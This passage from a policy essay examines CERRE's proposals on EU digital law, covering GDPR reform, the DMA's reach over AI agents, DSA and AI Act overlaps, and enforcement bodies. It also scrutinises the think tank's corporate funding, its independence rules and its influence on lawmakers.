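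The competition argument is strong, but the consent argument is weaker. The paper's own evidence shows that people rarely read banners, so the consent they give today is hardly informed either. The paper also acknowledges that browsers could validly transmit a refusal. Websites widely ignored an earlier signal, Do Not Track, because no law required them to honour it, and the proposal would create that obligation. Lawmakers could make only refusals binding, which would avoid the legal problem but not the loss of advertising revenue.

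Bassini and Firullo propose reform in three phases:

1. In the current negotiations, lawmakers should clarify the amendments, leave the GDPR's basic concepts alone and stop member states from adding consent requirements for AI training.
2. In its Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together, the Commission should align the GDPR and the AI Act on risk management, data governance and who is responsible for what.
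3. In the longer term, the EU should adapt the GDPR so that duties depend more on the actual risk. This would include rethinking the role of consent and the ban on using special categories of data.

The second phase would help the hiring vendor most, because the vendor now has to combine two sets of duties itself. The third phase is much more ambitious than the paper's cautious language suggests. The paper opposes changing the definition of personal data because it is fundamental, but the ban on using sensitive data without a specific exception is almost as fundamental. The paper also says that a risk-based approach would strengthen protection, but whether it did would depend on who assesses the risk and how often regulators check.

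### AI assistants and the DMA

It is unclear whether the DMA covers AI services at all. The law applies to a fixed list of services, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, once the Commission has designated the company that provides them as a gatekeeper. AI models and agents are not on the list as categories of their own.

In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) identify an immediate risk that companies controlling the services AI agents rely on could hold back rival agents to favour their own. A phone maker might, for example, let its own assistant read the user's calendar but refuse a competitor's assistant the same access. A more distant risk is that successful agents could become gatekeepers themselves and steer demand. An assistant that millions of people use to look for work could send them to whichever job site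 pays the most.

They think the DMA is probably the best instrument for keeping consumer-facing digital markets open to competitors. It is well suited to the immediate risk, since it already requires gatekeepers to let rivals use the same operating-system features as their own services. It is harder to apply to the distant risk. In *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, Göhsl (2025) considers it far from certain that the DMA applies to AI agents, because their business models differ so much. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and then uses them to give access to other services or control devices. This definition fits a job-search agent fairly well, but not a chatbot that answers only from its own model. Companies could offer much the same service and face different duties because of how they built it, as with Skype under the old telecoms rules.

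According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission concluded in its first review of the DMA, published on 28 April 2026, that the law does not need changing, and said that enforcement would turn to cloud services and AI. Whether the DMA covers AI agents will therefore depend on how the Commission, and eventually the courts, interpret the law's existing categories.

Opening a phone to rival assistants also creates a conflict with other laws, because a useful assistant may need access to messages, contacts and location. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) points out that the DMA has exemptions for privacy and security but does not specify how much harm is needed to trigger them, so it is unclear whether a slight security risk would override a large gain in competition. *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (de Streel and Monti, 2026) warns that overlaps without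 better coordination could lead to conflicting remedies and higher costs. The Commission and the EDPB have drafted joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR. Meyers and de Streel welcome the draft but say it leaves a number of questions open. An assistant developer would also need to know how the AI Act applies alongside these laws.

### The DSA and the wider rulebook

CERRE says little about how the AI Act and the DSA fit together. Meyers and de Streel illustrate the tensions in EU digital law with three examples, none of which involves the AI Act. Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025), in *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, use the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA as case studies.

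The gap matters because both laws require companies to manage "systemic risk", the DSA for very large platforms and search engines and the AI Act for the most powerful models. A search engine with a built-in chatbot may come under both. According to a recital in the AI Act, a platform that follows the DSA's risk rules should normally count as meeting the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate work, but a DSA assessment of a search engine may not cover whether the underlying model could help someone with a cyberattack.

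It also depends on the quality of the DSA assessments. CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA* repeats a 2023 call for benchmarks that show what good risk mitigation looks like. Without such benchmarks, a weak assessment done under one law could satisfy both laws.

Meyers and de Streel nevertheless want more laws of this type, which set goals and let firms decide how to reach them. They accept that this leaves the balance between competing goals uncertain, and suggest industry standards that firms could follow to be sure of complying. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* makes the opposing case, that the DSA and the AI Act give political discretion to actors outside the EU legislature. The hiring tool shows why this is a serious objection. If the law does not set a limit, a vendor, a platform or a standards committee has to decide how large a difference in rejection rates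 between ethnic groups is acceptable.

The proposals on law-making are more persuasive. Bassini and colleagues found that the Commission explained the values behind its digital laws well but underestimated their costs and took some of the economic benefits for granted. They recommend that Parliament and the Council assess the effects of their own major amendments. The AI Act would have been a good test case, since its chapter on general-purpose models was added during the negotiations. Bassini and Firullo criticise the Commission for later proposing the Digital Omnibus without a full impact assessment. Meyers and de Streel also propose that a body such as the European Court of Auditors regularly review the whole rulebook. They suggest an innovation prize for members of Parliament too, but this is less likely to affect how members vote.

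More than 270 authorities deal with the digital sector in Europe, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which Meyers and de Streel cite. Their moderate option is to build on the DMA High-Level Group, in which networks of regulators advise the Commission. The group would cover all the digital laws, include cybersecurity authorities and discuss individual cases. Lawmakers could also require regulators to consult one another before opening enforcement action.

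The radical option is a European Digital Enforcement Agency. It would take over the Commission's enforcement powers under the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act, while national regulators would handle smaller firms and complaints. It would be modelled on banking supervision, where the European Central Bank oversees the largest banks together with national authorities. The idea goes back to a 1994 report, and CERRE returned to it in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025). Meyers and de Streel believe that recent case law allows such an agency without a treaty change if its powers are precisely defined and courts can review its decisions.

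Their main reason is independence. The Commission negotiates with national governments and foreign powers while it enforces the law against companies those governments may want to protect. This is a real weakness, but an agency would still have to choose between competing goals, and Meyers and de Streel themselves want politicians to make the most important choices. The Omnibus has meanwhile moved in the other direction by giving the Commission's AI Office more supervisory responsibility. An agency also would not necessarily put the hiring tool under a single regulator, because the GDPR is not among the laws they name.

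A smaller reform would help sooner. Regulators report that legal limits on sharing evidence make cooperation hard, and the EDPS's *Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* (2025) asks the Commission to consider a law that would let them cooperate properly. If a data protection authority examined the vendor's ethnicity test and found that the tool discriminated, such a law would let it pass the results to the authority that supervises the tool under the AI Act.

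## Who pays for CERRE, whether it shows, and how Brussels receives the reports

Some of the companies that these recommendations would affect help pay for CERRE's work. Its two main sources of income are annual membership fees and sponsors' contributions to particular research projects. In its policy on transparency and independence, CERRE says fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024. Companyweb's business-register entry, *Informatie over CERRE*, gives a turnover of €2,677,929 for that year. If the 46% is a share of that turnover, fees brought in about €1.23 million and projects about €1.45 million.

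CERRE is small, with the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff. Its equity at the end of 2024 was €218,594, about one month's turnover, so it has little to fall back on if members or sponsors leave. It published 19 papers that year, averaging roughly €76,000 of project money each. The price of a paper depends on its format and on the number and size of the sponsors, according to *Shaping Policy and Regulation for Competitive and Green Democracies*, CERRE's brochure for prospective members. The average is a tiny sum for Amazon or Microsoft, but it is more than CERRE's entire 2024 profit of €57,532.

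### The companies behind the reports

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory (2021), which campaign against corporate influence on politics, found that eight of the ten digital companies with the largest EU lobbying budgets had links to CERRE. AALEP's *Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms* lists the eight as Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Huawei, Amazon, Qualcomm and Vodafone. Airbnb also had links to CERRE.

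The credits in CERRE's own AI reports are more recent and show who took part in each project:

| Report | Credited supporters |
|---|---|
| *Explaining the Black Box* (2020) | Facebook, Microsoft, Ofcom, Vodafone |
| *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (2021) | Google, Vodafone |
| *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) | Amazon, IBPT, Microsoft, TCS |
| *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) | Amazon, Apple, CnaM, Microsoft, Mozilla |

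TCS is the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services. IBPT is the Belgian telecoms regulator, also known as BIPT, and CnaM is the Irish media regulator.

These lists do not separate the organisations that paid from those that only took part. CERRE promises to name everyone who supported a project or sat on its steering committee, the group of members that comments on drafts. According to the brochure, regulators never sponsor projects, so IBPT and CnaM presumably gave only their time, and any sponsorship came from the companies listed with them.

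The list is misleading because including a regulator makes the funding look more balanced than it was. CERRE may simply want to disclose everyone who had a chance to comment, which is more than many think tanks do. It could fix the problem by marking which of those listed are sponsors.

### CERRE's rules on independence

CERRE has a reasonable case for its independence. Regulators and companies have equal rights in its governance, and most steering committees include organisations with conflicting interests. A senior academic reviews each paper. Sponsors may comment on drafts, and the authors must consider the comments but can reject them. They also have university posts, so they could lose a future CERRE project by annoying a sponsor, but not their main job.

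The mixed membership offers real protection when members' interests differ, as Apple's and Mozilla's do over how far a phone maker should open its system to rivals, but much less when they align. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft would all find it easier to develop AI if they did not need consent to train on personal data, and the only counterweight among the credited supporters of the data protection report is a media regulator.

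CERRE's membership rules make this worse. According to its *FAQs*, companies, universities and public authorities, including consumer and privacy authorities, can join. The eligible categories do not include consumer associations, trade unions or digital-rights groups. A company that sells hiring software could therefore sit on a steering committee that is closed to unions representing the people its software screens.

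CERRE's documents also give different accounts of how authors and sponsors communicate. Under its policy, communication between them is "exclusively conducted through the think tank's staff". In the brochure, CERRE offers steering-committee members the chance to "engage directly with the academic authors", attend workshops and comment on the direction of the project. Both accounts could be true if staff organise every meeting and forward all written comments. The policy may also be out of date. But a company deciding whether to join would reasonably expect to talk to the authors, which the policy appears to rule out.

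It is also unclear who decides a report's final content. The brochure leaves it "solely with the academic authors", while the policy gives the final decision to the project's lead academic, the academic directors and CERRE's Director General. The policy is a weaker guarantee of independence, because the Director General runs an organisation that needs its members to renew. The difference may just be loose drafting, since somebody has to be able to stop a bad paper being published under CERRE's name.

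Members have the most say before the research starts, when they can propose projects and comment on their scope. CERRE writes that they "play a central role in shaping the think tank's work programme". Projects bring in over half of CERRE's income, so a topic that no company or public institution will sponsor is probably harder to pursue. Peer review cannot correct for this, because reviewers only see papers that have been written.

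### The watchdogs' case

LobbyControl and CEO called CERRE's first study of the Digital Markets Act "rather balanced" and allowed that there might be no direct link to the agenda of the large technology companies. They were much harsher on ECIPE, another Brussels think tank. Before the Commission had published its proposals, ECIPE published a Google-sponsored estimate that new platform rules would cost the European economy about €85 billion.

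They object that CERRE, a leading think tank, relies on the digital industry for money while it assesses laws that affect the industry, and they expect the funding to influence its coverage in the medium term. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it had happened at CERRE, and their one example of CERRE's work suggests otherwise. Five years later, CERRE has published enough on digital law for someone to test the prediction properly.

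The French government's planning office reached a similar view. Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, found "no strict causal link" between funding and research, but argued that funding can influence which subjects and angles think tanks choose, especially where governance is weak. He ranked 20 think tanks by the diversity of their funding and put CERRE eighth, with 29 funders of three types.

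The score is the average of two scaled numbers, one for the count of funders and one for the count of funder types. CERRE has nearly as many funders as the European Policy Centre, which came second with 31, but the centre has five types of funder. Neither number reflects how much each funder gives, so a think tank with 29 equal contributors would get the same score as one with 29 contributors of the same types where three companies paid for almost everything.

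Blum also names CERRE as one of four think tanks that work on digital issues and receive money from companies such as Huawei and Shein, in amounts he compares to tens of thousands of euros. He does not specify which company pays which think tank, so it is unclear whether Shein funds CERRE. A contribution of €50,000, for example, would be about 2% of CERRE's turnover.

His paper has its own agenda, since it recommends that French companies spend more on think tanks to counter American influence, but its call for more transparency is sound. Bruegel, the top-ranked think tank, publishes how much each donor gives. CERRE's policy commits it to naming its supporters but not to publishing how much each one gives.

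The largest recent investigation of think tank funding in Brussels has little bearing on CERRE. Follow the Money's *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking* reports that the city's most influential think tanks get a third of their funding from American sources. The Good Lobby (2025) puts the American share at at least €115 million out of about €350 million. Neither summary mentions CERRE, and Blum points out that much of the American total went to institutions that are themselves American, such as Carnegie and the German Marshall Fund.

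### Do the recommendations follow the money?

One way to look for influence is to ask who would gain from CERRE's recommendations and who would lose:

| Recommendation | Who would gain | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Companies that train models | People who would rather give or refuse consent |
| Rethink compute thresholds and consider user numbers | Developers of large models with few users | Developers of smaller, popular models |
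| Let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms | Large model and cloud suppliers | Small vendors that need their information |
| Look at the role of platforms that offer models | Firms that get models there | Amazon and Google, which run such platforms |
| Share information about incidents along the value chain | Firms that build on other companies' models | Model developers |
| Keep the GDPR's definition of personal data | People whose data firms hold in coded form | Firms that could have escaped the GDPR |

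The proposals on AI training and supplier contracts suit large technology companies, as does CERRE's general preference for principles over detailed rules. In October 2020 Google told the Commission that it opposed "overly prescriptive obligations" for large platforms because they would soon be out of date. Meyers and colleagues gave much the same reason in 2025 for not prescribing every role in the AI value chain. LobbyControl and CEO regard Google's argument as an attempt to weaken the law.

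Meyers and colleagues suggest replacing the compute threshold with a count of users, which would not clearly favour the companies that train very large models. Those companies might like to see the threshold go, but a user count would still catch the most successful of them. The Meyers report also used Amazon's platform, Bedrock, as an example of a service the Act does not clearly cover, although Amazon was a credited supporter. Bassini and Firullo repeatedly warned that changes to the GDPR would be easier for large incumbents than for small firms.

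Neither matches nor mismatches between CERRE's recommendations and its funders' interests are good evidence of whether funding influences its reports. CERRE has so many funders with different interests that almost any recommendation will please one of them. Academics can also have good reasons for reaching a conclusion that suits a funder. For example, the French data protection authority and the EDPB, neither of which receives money from Amazon, took the same position on legitimate interest before CERRE did.

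A recommendation that goes against a sponsor's interests is weak evidence of independence. The sponsor may not mind a call for further guidance on model platforms, since guidance is much weaker than a legal duty, and a few critical passages make the rest of a report more credible. The recommendation may also benefit another sponsor.

Companies can also benefit from funding a think tank without altering its reports. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that technology companies fund think tanks whose honest analysis will mostly support them anyway. ITIF, an American think tank that SOMO criticised, replied that it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money and called the suggestion otherwise "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". ITIF may well be right about its conclusions, but its reply doesn't answer SOMO's argument, because a company that funds honest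 researchers who already agree with it still gets more papers on its side of the debate. SOMO does not apply the argument to CERRE, whose range of members makes it a less obvious case than ITIF.

The data protection paper, which Amazon supported, uses cost figures from Firullo's earlier report for Amazon. This is the most concrete tie to a funder in CERRE's AI work. The figures deserve less weight than independent ones, though the tie does not make them wrong, and much of the paper's economic argument rests on other studies. CERRE's rule that its academics must declare conflicts of interest is useful in cases like this.

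CERRE could provide better evidence by publishing the sponsors' comments on drafts together with the authors' replies, as some scientific journals do with peer reviews. Outsiders could then see what changed and why. Sponsors might write more cautiously, and CERRE might lose some of them, but publishing the comments and replies would still be a stronger guarantee than anything in the current policy. It would also let CERRE show that its authors do reject comments.

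### Officials, press and citations

European officials do attend CERRE's events. On 14 October 2020 Didier Reynders, then the commissioner for justice, told a CERRE online seminar that the Commission intended to legislate on AI the following year. This was news, because the annexes to the Commission's 2021 work programme did not list the initiative, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. But the plan dated back to the Commission's White Paper in February, and nothing suggests that it came from CERRE.

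Larouche and Schnurr presented their first papers on applying the Act at a public webinar on 4 February 2025. CERRE's *AI* (2025) event page lists five panellists: Elinor Wahal of the Commission's AI Office, a board member of the Belgian regulator BIPT, and representatives of Amazon, Booking.com and TCS. Amazon's speaker leads its advocacy on EU AI policy. BIPT, Amazon and TCS also supported the November report. This fits CERRE's practice of offering steering-committee members speaking slots at launches. Nobody on the panel represented consumers, workers or a rights group.

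Other CERRE panels have had a wider range of speakers. At CERRE's *Digital Platforms Summit 2026*, speakers from Google and Apple appeared on the same programme as the browser maker Mozilla, the search engine DuckDuckGo and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression. Mozilla and DuckDuckGo compete with Google and Apple, so they have a commercial reason to contradict them in public. The AI webinar had less of this tension, although all five panellists spoke on the record and anyone can still watch the recording.

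Much of CERRE's other activity is private. It held a members-only breakfast in the European Parliament in June 2026 and scheduled a private session on agentic AI for September. Its brochure offers members off-the-record meetings with policymakers, where they can learn how officials are thinking and "anticipate shifts in direction early". Membership fees would therefore buy companies access to officials that a rejected job applicant, for example, does not have, even if no sponsor changed a sentence in a report. Regulators and academics get the same access, and officials may find it useful to hear from all of them together.

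Press coverage of the AI reports is harder to judge. The specialist news service MLex covered the data protection paper under the headline *Privacy, AI innovation aren't inherently at odds in EU Digital Omnibus*, which is close to the paper's main message. MLex is behind a paywall and sells mainly to people who follow regulation professionally, a small audience but the right one for a report on the GDPR. According to CERRE's list of coverage, the Financial Times and Associated Press quoted Meyers in June 2026 on Europe's technology policy and its dependence on advanced AI, but those quotes were not about the AI Act reports.

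A citation is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that someone has at least come across the work. Blum cites a November 2025 comment by Schnurr on the Digital Omnibus, alongside pieces from Bruegel and other institutes, to show the range of think-tank opinion on digital regulation. So a French government office knows what CERRE's academics think, but it used the comment to describe the debate and did not adopt Schnurr's position.

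CERRE itself claims far more, describing its reports in the brochure as "frequently cited in policy debates" and writing that its insights influence decision-makers. As evidence, it cites early exchanges with the people who draft laws and growing numbers of website visitors and of newsletter, LinkedIn and YouTube subscribers. In 2024 its 24 events drew 7,635 views on YouTube, according to CERRE's *Impact & Figures*, or about 320 each. A small audience could still matter a great deal if it included the right officials, but subscriber numbers cannot show whether any of them changed their minds.

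Showing that CERRE influenced lawmakers would require a specific and fairly new recommendation, published before the decision, that lawmakers then adopted, preferably with a document connecting the two. There is little such evidence so far. Others had made the same request on software liability before CERRE did, and lawmakers had settled the text on bias testing and the high-risk rules before CERRE's papers came out. CERRE's academics may have made the same points earlier in private meetings, which would leave no public trace.

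The AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification are a better test of CERRE's influence, because Schnurr's proposals came out in time to affect them and some, such as the periodic check on accumulated updates, are unusual enough to recognise. If the final guidelines include that check, it will be much stronger evidence of influence than any of CERRE's panels.
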